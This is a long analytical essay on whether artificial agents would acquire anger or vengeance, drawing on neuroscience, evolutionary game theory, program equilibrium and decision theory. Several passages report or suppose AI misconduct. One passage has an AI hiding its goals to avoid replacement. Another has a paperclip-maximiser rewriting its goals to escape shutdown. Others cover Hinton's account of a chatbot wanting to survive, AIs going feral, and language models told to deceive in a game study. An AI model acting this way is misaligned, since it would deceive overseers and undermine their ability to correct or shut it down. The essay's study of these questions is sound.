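Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has tried to identify this machinery in people. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, last revised in 2025, he divides the brain into parts that learn from experience, mainly the cortex, and parts with genetically specified circuits, in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He places social drives in the second group. His main example is the desire for others to like and admire us. Small children crave admiration even when it does nothing for them, and adults don't value it in proportion to its usefulness. Byrnes would be happier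 to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. Some psychopaths seem to lack the desire almost entirely. If people learned the desire only because it was useful, he would expect it to vary less from person to person, since practically everyone learns useful habits such as scratching an itch with their fingernails.

These circuits must trigger innate reactions to things you learn during your life, which is difficult because your genes can't specify which brain cells will represent those things. If Rita says something about politics that implies you are stupid, for example, the insult has to set off an innate reaction even though you had to learn about Rita, politics and hints. Byrnes suggests that recognising a feeling in someone else briefly produces a weak version of the signals you would have if you felt it yourself,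 as when you wince at a punch to another person's stomach. The circuits can respond to those signals in different ways. For instance, if you are angry with someone, noticing that they are calm and happy may make you angrier. Byrnes offers this only as a sketch. He develops it in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), where he traces spite and the sense of justice to the same set of innate reactions.

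If Byrnes is right, a machine wouldn't acquire human anger just by getting better at learning. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Orangutans are intelligent and live mostly alone. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. These comparisons support the claim that intelligence and the drive to dominate are separate. They are weaker evidence about retaliation, because cooperative animals may also need to deal with cheats.

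People who agree that intelligence alone doesn't produce social drives can draw opposite conclusions about safety. LeCun and Zador thought it unlikely that machines would end up ruling us by accident. Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, predicts that a superintelligent AI would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefited it, and wouldn't care who lived or died. An agent without anger could still be dangerous, since it might harm people who had never wronged it.

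On a stricter view, emotion depends on being alive. The New Atlantis essay *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*, which criticizes Yudkowsky, quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who traced fear and the other emotions to an organism's need to keep renewing itself through metabolism. That would rule out fear in any ordinary machine, whatever its history. But having something to lose seems to be enough for functional fear, as with the robot that moves more cautiously when its battery is low.

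### From a shared problem to a shared solution

Defenders of the game-theoretic view can reply that similar traits often evolve more than once. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes in which a lens focuses an image onto light-sensitive cells. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved wings separately. If the physics of light and air can lead such different animals to similar designs, perhaps the problem of defection leads agents to anger.

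Narrower problems have more similar solutions. There are only a few ways to form a sharp image, although scallops do it with mirrors and flies see through many small lenses. Surviving winter is a much broader problem, and animals solve it by growing fur, migrating, hibernating, huddling together or lighting fires. Flight is somewhere in between. Birds fly with feathers, bats with skin stretched between long fingers and airliners with rigid wings, but all stay up by pushing air downwards.

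Deterrence is like flight in that there is more than one way to achieve it. A contract with a penalty can deter people, as a bad temper can. So we might expect agents that rely on deterrence to have some way of penalizing wrongdoers, just as we expect anything that flies on wings to push air down. We have much less reason to expect anger in particular, which may be more like feathers. Even deterrence is only one option for the trader, who just wants to stop losing crates. He could also build thicker walls, hire a guard or take out insurance.

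Eyes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the animals that evolved them were related. Octopuses and people inherited light-sensitive proteins from a common ancestor, so neither evolved eyes from scratch. The animals that we know get angry are related too, and they all have bodies that others can injure, whereas a machine might have neither that ancestry nor such a body.

### Agents without peers

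Some agents have nobody to be angry with. A machine that mines an uninhabited moon could use something like fear, because it might fall off a cliff or run out of power. But nobody is there to rob it, and a reputation for revenge wouldn't reduce physical dangers like these.

A temper could even harm such a machine. Suppose a hot-tempered trader deters every would-be thief, saving $200 each time, but once a year spends $500 hunting for a thief when a crate has only been misplaced. With three would-be thieves a year, his temper saves him $600 and costs him $500. With two, it saves only $400, and he would be better off without it. With none, as on the moon, he would lose $500.

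Vengefulness can deter only those who respond to threats. Weeds compete with a farmer's wheat, but he can't deter them by being vengeful. There may also be no defection to punish if all the agents want the same thing. Yudkowsky points out that a community of AIs could share the same goals, whereas evolution gave each person goals centred on himself. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma care only about the sum of their payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each of them, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Each then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Many copies of one program might be in this position if they all served the same goal rather than each pursuing its own success.

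An agent far stronger than its neighbours might not need deterrence either, because it could prevent them from robbing it. Yudkowsky thinks self-interest would lead AIs to cooperate with people only while the two were roughly equal in power.

These cases refute the claim that *any* effective agent would have anger and vengeance. Defenders can limit the claim to agents in a shared world, as the argument's first premise did, but they also need those agents to have conflicting goals, roughly equal power and neighbours that respond to threats. Human ancestors fit that description fairly well, so defenders who narrow the claim this way accept much of the historical view. The narrower claim could still cover many machines, because agents that spend most of their time alone can still have rivals, as male orangutans do when they sometimes fight over females.

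### Whether machines could acquire a similar past

Training also selects some behaviours over others, so machines may have a history of selection too. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* discusses an argument of this kind by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the only three conditions natural selection needs: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit the differences. Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive economy will meet these conditions, and that selection will therefore make them selfish and power-seeking.

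The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding, but they have also produced fighting dogs. The temperament that selection favours therefore depends on what the selector wants. A developer that discards every model that threatens its customers is selecting against retaliation, whereas an army might select for it.

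An intelligent machine might hide its real goals so that its developers would keep it. Boudry and Friederich answer that the machine would already have to be selfish to do this, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to the claim that selection creates selfish machines. But a machine with an unselfish goal, such as reducing traffic, might also hide it if it expected its developers to replace it. Boudry and Friederich set that kind of reasoning aside to concentrate on natural selection.

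Yudkowsky had already considered that engineers might evolve AIs. He expected them to test each AI separately, perhaps on a set of problems, and thought this would most likely produce an AI that wanted to solve those problems. More humanlike traits would require conditions closer to those in which humans evolved. To evolve people's flattering beliefs about themselves, for example, AIs would have to compete and cooperate, have opportunities to lie, and have something like a face that revealed what they really believed. He thought nobody could create all these conditions by accident.

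Competition among machines might still create part of such a past. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs could "go feral", as domestic animals do when they escape and breed without human control. If such AIs copied themselves and competed for computing time and money, blind selection could shape them much as it shaped wild animals. Intelligent machines could, however, plan how their successors would turn out, which might prevent this. For vengeance to spread, the machines would also need to recognise one another's dispositions and not make too many mistakes, as in the trust game. Researchers can test part of this by letting simulated agents learn in a shared environment.

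A capable reasoner might not need a social and evolutionary past, because it could work out the value of deterrence for itself. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, an online post, makes a similar reply to LeCun, arguing that a machine with no instinct for dominance might still seek it as a means to some other goal. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports a related argument from Hinton, who thinks that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. Hinton had earlier described a test in which researchers let a chatbot learn that it would be shut down, and had concluded, "They want to survive like we do." But like Omohundro's chess-playing robot, such an agent could protect itself without valuing survival for its own sake. Similarly, a machine that worked out the value of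 deterrence would have a reason to punish some thieves, but it needn't want any of them to suffer.

Most machines wouldn't have to discover retaliation for themselves. Yudkowsky himself thought an AI was unlikely to do so, partly because it would already have read so much of the internet, including thousands, if not millions, of hints that people hit back. This is a large concession, because it means a machine with no social past could learn from the results of ours, and language models do learn from this kind of writing. Yudkowsky thought a fairly stupid AI might copy the idea of punching back without understanding it, and might just as easily try to strangle its attacker or burst into tears.

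## The view that artificial agents can deter and cooperate without emotions

A machine trained on enough writing about people will be able to predict that retaliation deters them. It must still convince them that it would retaliate even when doing so would leave it worse off. Hirshleifer and Frank thought that anger makes people's threats convincing in this way, but anger is only one *commitment device*, or way of binding oneself to do later what one would then prefer not to do. The trader could instead leave a deposit with a lawyer and forfeit it if he ever lets a thief go. Pursuit costs him $300 more than writing off a crate, so any deposit larger than that makes pursuit the cheaper choice. Thieves who know about the deposit have as much reason to stay away as they would if he were quick to anger.

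The lawyer has to find out about each theft and check what the trader did about it, which is expensive and sometimes impossible. A program might not need the lawyer. It follows its code, so anyone who can read the code may be able to work out how the program will respond before dealing with it.

### Cooperation between exact copies

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Each player writes a program instead of choosing a move. A computer gives each program the text of the other, runs both once and plays the moves they output. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

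If you and I both submit this program, the texts match and we get 3 points each. If I submit anything else, yours defects and I get 1 at best. Neither of us can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*. It sustains cooperation without reputation or emotion in a game we play only once. I would still earn 5 instead of 3 if my program could switch to defection after reading yours, but it can't.

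Tennenholtz proved a much more general result. Some program equilibrium produces any outcome that gives each player at least as much as he could guarantee himself if all the others did their worst to him. Everyone submits the same program, and if one player submits a different one, the others' programs do whatever hurts him most, even if it also hurts the other players. The programs are disposed to retaliate without any anger, and this disposition harms nobody as long as everyone submits the expected program.

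The result also covers unfair outcomes, so readable code can enforce a bargain but doesn't determine which one the players will reach. Suppose the agreed program makes me always cooperate and lets you defect half the time. I average 1.5 points and you average 4. I can't do better by submitting a different program, because yours would then always defect and leave me with at most 1 point.

Exact matching is also fragile. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that one stray space would make two such programs defect, as would writing the same rule in a different order ("if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate"). *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a comment in the code, which has no effect on what a program does. If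 two firms' programs had traded peacefully for years and an engineer at one firm added a comment, the programs would stop trading.

### Cooperation by proof

Programs could avoid this problem by responding to what the other program will do instead of how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that will defect, so it can't be cheated.

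When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate. Each does so only if it can prove that the other will, but this circularity doesn't prevent them from finding the proofs, because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each FairBot would find it, learn that the other was going to cooperate, and cooperate. So the statement "both FairBots cooperate" would be true if it were provable, and anyone can establish this by reading the two programs. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages.

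FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues regarded this as a flaw and designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows what each row's program earns against each column's program, using the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

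| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The philosopher Peter Danielson had reached a similar result with simpler players in *Artificial Morality* (1992). His players were short programs that could examine one another before moving. The conditional cooperator cooperated with anyone who would cooperate with it. The reciprocal cooperator cooperated only with players whose cooperation depended on its own, and it did better than the conditional cooperator when there were unconditional cooperators to exploit. Danielson wanted to know whether it could be rational to be moral, and his best player was only partly moral, because it cooperated only with players that could punish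 it for defecting. Tennenholtz described his own programs as a rigorous way to make the kind of conditional move that Danielson had discussed.

Proofs may be impractical for the machines people build. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

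### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead simulate the other program to see what it does. But if each simulates the other, the simulated copies start simulations of their own, and neither program ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a little randomness. Its program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

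Suppose ε is 0.05 and two of these programs meet. Each level of simulation has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain stops after 20 levels on average. The innermost program cooperates, the one simulating it copies that move, and cooperation passes back up the chain to the real players. Against Oesterheld's program, a program that always defects earns 5 in the 5 per cent of cases where his program cooperates without running a simulation and 1 otherwise. That averages 1.2, whereas cooperating would earn it 3.

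Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat, but his program uses simulation instead of experience from earlier rounds, so it can retaliate in a game with only one round. This matters for the argument about anger because calculating agents seemed most likely to need anger when dealing with strangers they would never meet again.

Both methods assume that each program can see all of the other's code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave each program only a belief about which program it was facing. If the belief carries no information, the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma again. In their experiments, programs with more information could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium, and simulated evolution also selected more cooperation.

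### Language models as readers

Language models can often predict what a program will do by reading its code, without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent when they had scrambled every name in the code. The models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

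The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Before writing each new program, a copy could read its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their own score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceivers tried to exploit others more often but gained little by it. When the researchers used the average scores to simulate evolution in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, plain score-maximisers displaced both. After the first exchange of programs, the new programs relied less on reading the opponent's code and more on the opponent's past moves, as tit-for-tat does. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can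 understand one another's programs than that they need to do so to cooperate.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, used strategies written as short documents in ordinary English instead of code. One player could share 60 units equally with another or take them all, and a language model determined the choice by applying the first player's document to the second player's. Glass assumed that extra units are worth less the more a player has, so sharing lowers the giver's score by 0.68 points and raises the receiver's by 3.43. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself. These are the three best and the two worst strategies.

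| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with this strategy | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share with everyone | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

The coalition gained by taking from strategies that tolerated exploiters, but it finished just behind Mirror because Chivalry punished it for exploiting generous strategies. PrudentBot and the reciprocal cooperator also exploit harmless players, so they could be punished in the same way if others protected those players.

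These rankings depend on which nine strategies Glass included and on the language model used as the judge. When Mirror meets Mirror, both sharing and both taking would be equally consistent, and the model chose sharing. Two other models agreed with it on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, and most of the disagreements were about who counted as a wrongdoer. That is a small error rate, but being misread can do a strategy serious harm, since losing a share lowers its payoff about five times as much as giving one.

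### Keeping a threat by reasoning alone

Glass concludes that his game rewards *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares proposed in 2017. Under its main rival, causal decision theory, an agent chooses whichever action has the best consequences from now on. Taking gains the first player 0.68 points in any single round, so an agent that followed causal decision theory round by round would always take and finish last. Functional decision theory is one of several theories that evaluate policies instead of isolated acts. An agent using it works out which policy would best serve its goals, given that others may predict that policy, and follows it even when doing so leads to a loss.

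Suppose a machine that reasons like this runs the warehouse, and each thief predicts its policy correctly with probability r. Thieves steal only if they expect it to write off the crate. A policy of pursuit loses $500 whenever a thief predicts wrongly, an average of $500(1 − r) per thief. A policy of writing crates off loses $200 whenever a thief predicts correctly, an average of $200r. Pursuit is the better policy when r is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If thieves are right 90 per cent of the time, pursuit costs an average of $50 per thief and writing crates off costs $180. The machine would therefore pursue even a thief who was leaving the country for good, and it would do so without wanting him to suffer.

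The same reasoning can make the machine refuse extortion. Suppose someone threatens to burn $10,000 of goods unless it pays $1,000. If its policy is to pay, it loses $1,000 to every would-be extortionist. A policy of refusing will deter most of them, and it costs less as long as fewer than one in ten would-be extortionists burn the goods anyway.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected to this kind of reasoning in a 2018 review of functional decision theory. He argued that someone who already faces a blackmailer does better by paying, and that refusing isn't rational even though it may be useful to be the sort of agent that refuses. Defenders reply that such agents seldom face blackmailers and so end up better off. The two sides largely agree about what happens to each sort of agent but disagree about what to call rational. The disagreement matters less for a machine that can change itself,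 since even one that follows causal decision theory would have reason to adopt a policy of refusing before anyone threatened it.

Applying the theory raises harder problems. A policy deters a thief only if his prediction depends on what the machine would do. If he goes by a hunch about warehouses in general, pursuing him achieves nothing. An extortionist can also adopt a policy, such as carrying out every threat whatever he predicts about his victims, in the hope that victims who foresee this will pay. If his victim has a policy of never paying, he burns the goods. Choosing between policies instead of acts doesn't settle whether the extortionist or the victim should give way.

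### Rewriting goals to bargain better

An agent could also make its threats credible by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that a general-purpose AI might do this by rewriting its utility function, which describes what it values and by how much. They imagine an AI that cares only about making paperclips and expects its programmers to switch it off. If it promised to look after them, they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. Later it makes itself strongly averse to giving in to blackmail and ensures that potential blackmailers know.

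Threats work similarly. Miller and colleagues quote Omohundro's suggestion that an AI might give itself a goal "which encourages revenge even if it is costly" and then show that goal to opponents. They think an AI would generally make such changes only if it expected them to advance its old goals, cared how others would treat it, and had goals that others could at least partly observe. An AI with no serious rivals would have no reason to make them.

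They also argue that AIs in fierce competition might end up with almost the same goals. Suppose everyone wants a partner who cares about treating partners well. An AI that gives this 51 per cent of the weight in its goals will attract partners away from one that gives it 50 per cent, and a third that gives it 52 per cent will attract partners away from both. If losing a few partners is fatal, each AI has to keep raising the percentage, until the survivors care about little except influencing one another.

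This conclusion requires a lot of competition and very little cooperation. AIs that could read and trust one another's goals well enough to bargain this way might also be able to agree on a limit that let them all keep most of their original goals. If their goals did converge, they would converge on whatever influences others best, which could be revenge, reliability or generosity. Miller and colleagues deliberately leave aside which decision theory an AI would use, but this matters to their argument because an AI that reasoned about policies could make the same threats without changing its goals.

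If an AI rewrote its goals to value punishment, and would then harm a thief at a loss to itself with no later gain in prospect, that would be vengeance as defined here, whatever its reason for adopting the goal. It is less clear whether the AI would also have a functional desire for revenge, since valuing punishment need not interrupt its other work or narrow its attention as a grievance does in people. The AI could also set more precise limits than evolution did, by capping the punishment, exempting accidents and stopping once the thief had paid compensation. But it couldn't keep the power to delete the goal whenever punishment meant a loss, or thieves would expect it to do that instead of punishing them.

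The warehouse machine could deter a thief who knew its goals by giving itself either a bonus for punishing theft or a penalty for leaving it unpunished, but only with the penalty would it prefer that no theft occur. Suppose it gives itself a bonus worth $600 for every thief it punishes. Pursuit costs $500, so a theft followed by pursuit is now worth $100 to it, and it would leave the door unlocked. If it instead gives itself a penalty of $400 for every theft it leaves unpunished, writing off a crate costs it $600 and pursuit costs $500. It will therefore pursue thieves, but would still rather that nobody stole anything.

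### Racing to commit

If two agents can both commit themselves, each may want to do so first. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the danger of such races in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019). In the earlier example of pairs dividing $100, two players who are both committed to getting $70 end up with nothing. But a machine that irrevocably demands $70 before the other has decided anything will probably get it, so each has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully or learned much about the other.

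Being able to read code doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. A program that reads its opponent's code and chooses the best response will accept $30 from a program that can't read code and demands $70 regardless of its opponent.

Yudkowsky has suggested a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to resist exploitation without always refusing to deal. In this case, a machine that treats $50 as fair could accept the demand for $70 only 70 per cent of the time. The other machine would then average $49, less than the $50 it would have got by asking for half. The machine that resists would average $21, which is less than the $30 it would get by always giving in but more than the nothing it would get by always refusing. The two still can't reach an equal split if the machine demanding $70 committed itself before considering how anyone might respond.

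### Errors and spite

Threats carried out by mistake may be more dangerous with software than with angry people, who usually need some time to act and may calm down or learn the truth first. A program can carry out its threat in a fraction of a second because an engineer added a comment, a search for a proof ran out of time, or a language model misread a cooperative document. The programs Tennenholtz used for his general result do the most damage because they respond to any difference with the worst punishment available.

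Training might also unintentionally produce a wish to harm others. Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk examined this possibility in *Making AIs Less Likely to Be Spiteful* (2023). They call an agent spiteful if it values the frustration of other agents' preferences for its own sake. Unlike vengeance, spite doesn't require that anyone has wronged the agent.

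This could happen, for example, if agents are scored against each other. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make another lose 4. If training rewards the agent's own total, harming an innocent partner lowers its reward by 1. If training rewards its lead over the partner, the same act raises its reward by 3. After enough training, the agent might harm others only when this improves its score, or it might come to value their losses in themselves and keep harming them after the contest ends. Macé and colleagues don't establish how likely this risk is, but their argument gives developers a reason to be careful with rewards based on rank and rewards for punishing.

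### Giving threats a harmless target

Some researchers have looked for ways to make threats less destructive when deterrence or bargaining fails. Tobias Baumann, who studies how to prevent large-scale future suffering, proposed giving an AI a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal meant only to draw threats away from what really matters.

Suppose the owner of the warehouse machine makes it care about a painted stone as much as it cares about $10,000 of goods. An extortionist can then threaten to smash the stone instead of burning the goods. He has just as good a chance of getting his $1,000, and smashing a stone is easier than burning a warehouse. If 2 per cent of threats end with the target destroyed because of some mistake, each threat against the goods costs the owner $200 on average, compared with ten cents for a threat against a stone worth $5.

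The machine has to resist threats to the stone exactly as firmly as it resists threats to the goods. If it gave in more easily, it would attract more extortionists, and if it gave in less easily, they would go back to threatening the goods. Oesterheld and Conitzer generalized the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). They looked for instructions people could give their bargaining agents that would leave every side at least as well off as before, however the bargaining turned out.

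A surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, and it works only if the extortionist believes the machine really has that goal. He knows the owner bought the stone for $5, and if he suspects the machine is only pretending to care about it, he will threaten the goods instead.

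## Whether a vengeful disposition can be recognised or faked

A vengeful temper protects its owner only if other people believe in it. Someone who could fake it convincingly would do even better, because she would get the protection without the losses she would suffer by taking revenge. If nobody can tell such pretenders from the truly vengeful, the pretenders should multiply until a show of temper frightens no one. The argument that anger works as a commitment therefore depends on *observability*, the degree to which other agents can tell what disposition an agent really has.

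### Hidden and visible preferences

In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced indirect evolution, which gives a test for claims of this kind. A taste for revenge passes only if people who have it do at least as well materially as people who don't.

Suppose revenge in the trust game lowers the avenger's payoff by 2 and the betrayer's by 4. Partners know what share of the population is vengeful but can't tell which people are. A partner gets 1 by cooperating, 2 by betraying someone who isn't vengeful, and −2 by betraying someone who is. He therefore cooperates if more than a quarter of the people he might meet are vengeful.

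If everyone starts out vengeful, partners cooperate with everyone. But partners sometimes betray by mistake, and only vengeful people take a loss to punish them, so the unvengeful do a little better and gradually take over. Once fewer than a quarter of the population are vengeful, partners betray anyone who trusts them, and people stop trusting. The vengeful continue to decline even then, because they still take a loss to retaliate whenever they trust someone by accident and are betrayed.

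The economists Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2001) proved that if agents meet at random and can't see each other's preferences, a stable population must play an equilibrium of the game whose payoffs determine which preferences spread. A hidden preference can't change how others treat you, so it can only lower your payoff. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, everyone ends up defecting.

This doesn't quite rule out vengeance, because vengeful people lose nothing from a threat that nobody tests. If partners never made mistakes, a vengeful population could enjoy the gains from trust indefinitely without taking revenge on anyone. Unvengeful people can overtake them because partners do make mistakes, and vengeful people lose out by avenging them.

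Eddie Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) later studied pairs of players who see each other's preferences always, never or some of the time. When preferences are always visible, a population can be stable only if it plays efficiently, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual cooperation. Otherwise, newcomers who recognise one another could cooperate among themselves, play against everyone else as the existing population does, and earn more than the rest. Even a small chance of recognition can upset an inefficient equilibrium that would be stable if preferences were completely hidden. But the preferences that sustain efficient play needn't be vengeful.

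Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel (2007) showed that some departure from self-interest almost always survives when preferences are visible. Their argument relied on the fact that a small departure loses little directly and can gain more by changing what others do. Suppose two farmers sell wheat in the same market, and the price of a sack in dollars is 12 minus the total number of sacks they bring. If both care only about money, each brings 4 sacks and earns $16. Suppose instead that one of them likes selling for its own sake and brings 4.2. If her rival doesn't know this, he still brings 4, and she earns $15.96. If he does know, his best response is to bring 3.9, and she earns $16.38.

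Her odd taste costs her 4 cents if it is hidden and gains her 38 cents if it is visible. A self-interested farmer already maximises her profit, and the profit curve is nearly flat around its maximum, so a small departure loses her very little. The rival's response changes her profit by much more. The argument requires choices that can vary by degrees and a rival whose response affects her payoff. Heifetz and colleagues also allowed for errors in reading preferences, but only under restrictions that the trust game doesn't meet, as Friedman and Singh point out.

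### When people misread one another

Real tempers are partly visible. In Friedman and Singh's full model, a partner gets an imperfect impression of whether the first player is vengeful. In their main example, this impression is wrong 10 per cent of the time, players make mistakes in their actions 5 per cent of the time, and revenge again lowers the avenger's payoff by 2 and the betrayer's by 4. How players behave depends on how many of them are vengeful.

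| Share of vengeful people | What people try to do | Vengeful person's average | Unvengeful person's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Nobody trusts, and partners betray anyone who does | −0.140 | −0.045 |
| A few, such as 10% | Only the vengeful trust, and partners cooperate with those who look vengeful | 0.418 | −0.036 |
| More than 75% | Everyone trusts, and partners cooperate with everyone | 0.760 | 0.855 |

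When a few people are vengeful, they do much better than the rest and their share grows. The unvengeful do better when nearly everyone is vengeful, because partners no longer check who is vengeful and who isn't. The shares of the two types can settle only where neither type has an advantage.

With these figures, that happens when 75 per cent are vengeful. Of 1,000 people, 750 are then vengeful and 75 of those look mild, while 225 of the 250 mild people also look mild. A partner who betrays someone mild-looking therefore has a one in four chance of losing 4. This average loss of 1 cancels the 1 he gains by betraying her, so he does equally well by cooperating. If about 8 per cent of partners betray people who look mild and the others cooperate with everyone, both types average about 0.73, so neither has an advantage.

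This calculation holds the level of vengefulness fixed. Friedman and Singh let it change too, and assume that more vengeful people are easier to recognise. They find only two long-run outcomes. In one, nobody is vengeful and people gain from trust only by accident. In the other, vengeful and unvengeful people coexist and both gain.

The outcome without trust is always possible. The better one requires the rate of mistakes in action to be below about 23 per cent if people read tempers fairly well, or about 13 per cent if they read them poorly. The proof doesn't settle whether a population would reach the better outcome. In simulations, populations that began near it seemed to approach it on average over time.

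So vengeance can survive even when people can't always recognise it, but only alongside people who benefit from a reputation for vengeance without sharing the losses it brings. The model also implies that the long-run level of vengefulness falls as perception improves, because people need less of it when partners can notice a moderate temper. Yet partners then misread people more often, since a moderate temper is harder to tell from none at all.

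### How vengeance begins and how impostors spread

Neither outcome explains how a population gets from no vengeance to enough of it, which Friedman and Singh call the *threshold problem*. They suggest that vengeance began in small groups whose members met repeatedly, and *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups* (Friedman and Singh, 2004) adds gossip to this explanation. A victim can tell her neighbours what happened, and they can stop dealing with the betrayer, which hurts the betrayer at very little loss to her. If gossip reduces her loss from inflicting one unit of harm from 0.5 to 0.05, she needs a vengefulness of just over 0.05 to deter betrayal, instead of just over 0.5. Friedman and Singh compare these repeated dealings to scaffolding, because vengefulness no longer needs their support once it is strong enough to deter strangers.

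The other difficulty is the *mimicry problem*, which they explain with butterflies. Monarchs feed on milkweed, which makes them unpleasant to eat, so birds learn to avoid their orange and black wings. Viceroys have nearly the same markings and get the same protection, though in this account they don't eat milkweed. In the trust game, an unvengeful person who could pass perfectly as vengeful would earn slightly more than a truly vengeful person, and about 0.9 more than an openly unvengeful person in a distrustful population. Selection should therefore strongly favour convincing mimics. But if mimics become so common that most orange butterflies are edible, a hungry bird does well to taste one and spit it out if necessary, and the markings no longer protect either species.

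According to Collins, Frank argued that emotions are reliable signals because they are hard to fake, and that people would stop relying on them if they were easy to copy. The anthropologists Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) argue in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* that this difficulty may not last, because when faking is hard, selection would strongly favour any mutation that makes it easy. They consider an arms race more plausible, in which signallers get better at deceiving, receivers get more sceptical, and people cooperate often but occasionally exploit one another. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* attributes to Frank the related point that selection should favour more scrutiny where being cheated does more harm.

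Friedman and Singh's solution relies on groups. Members of a small group know one another too well for faking vengefulness to work. Outsiders don't know them individually, but can often tell which group they belong to and what reputation it has. Each member is then tempted to benefit from the group's fierce reputation while quietly letting offenders go. To prevent this, the group gives lower status to members who fall short of its standard, and status affects who gets the best land or marriage partners.

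A group that punishes small lapses lightly will always get small lapses, so it has to demand more vengefulness than it needs. In their example, a group whose members believe the right level of vengefulness is 3 might get an actual level of 2. This could help explain why codes of honour call for more vengeance than the people who live by them take.

This solution shifts part of the problem from individuals to groups, because impostors can copy a group's badges just as they can copy a person's scowl. Friedman and Singh mention Indian villages where dress codes kept lower castes from passing as higher ones, and note that such codes are much harder to enforce in towns and cities. In their later paper, they still considered mimicry an open problem for large populations without groups.

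### Binmore's objection and what might survive it

Some critics think Frank's theory fails regardless of whether people can fake their emotions. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1986 that it is rational to be a "constrained maximizer", someone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with people she expects to do the same, even though defecting would give her a higher payoff. The economist Ken Binmore attacked this idea in 1994, concluding that games with constrained maximization make no consistent mathematical sense. In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) endorse Binmore's conclusion and argue that Frank's theory depends on Gauthier's idea.

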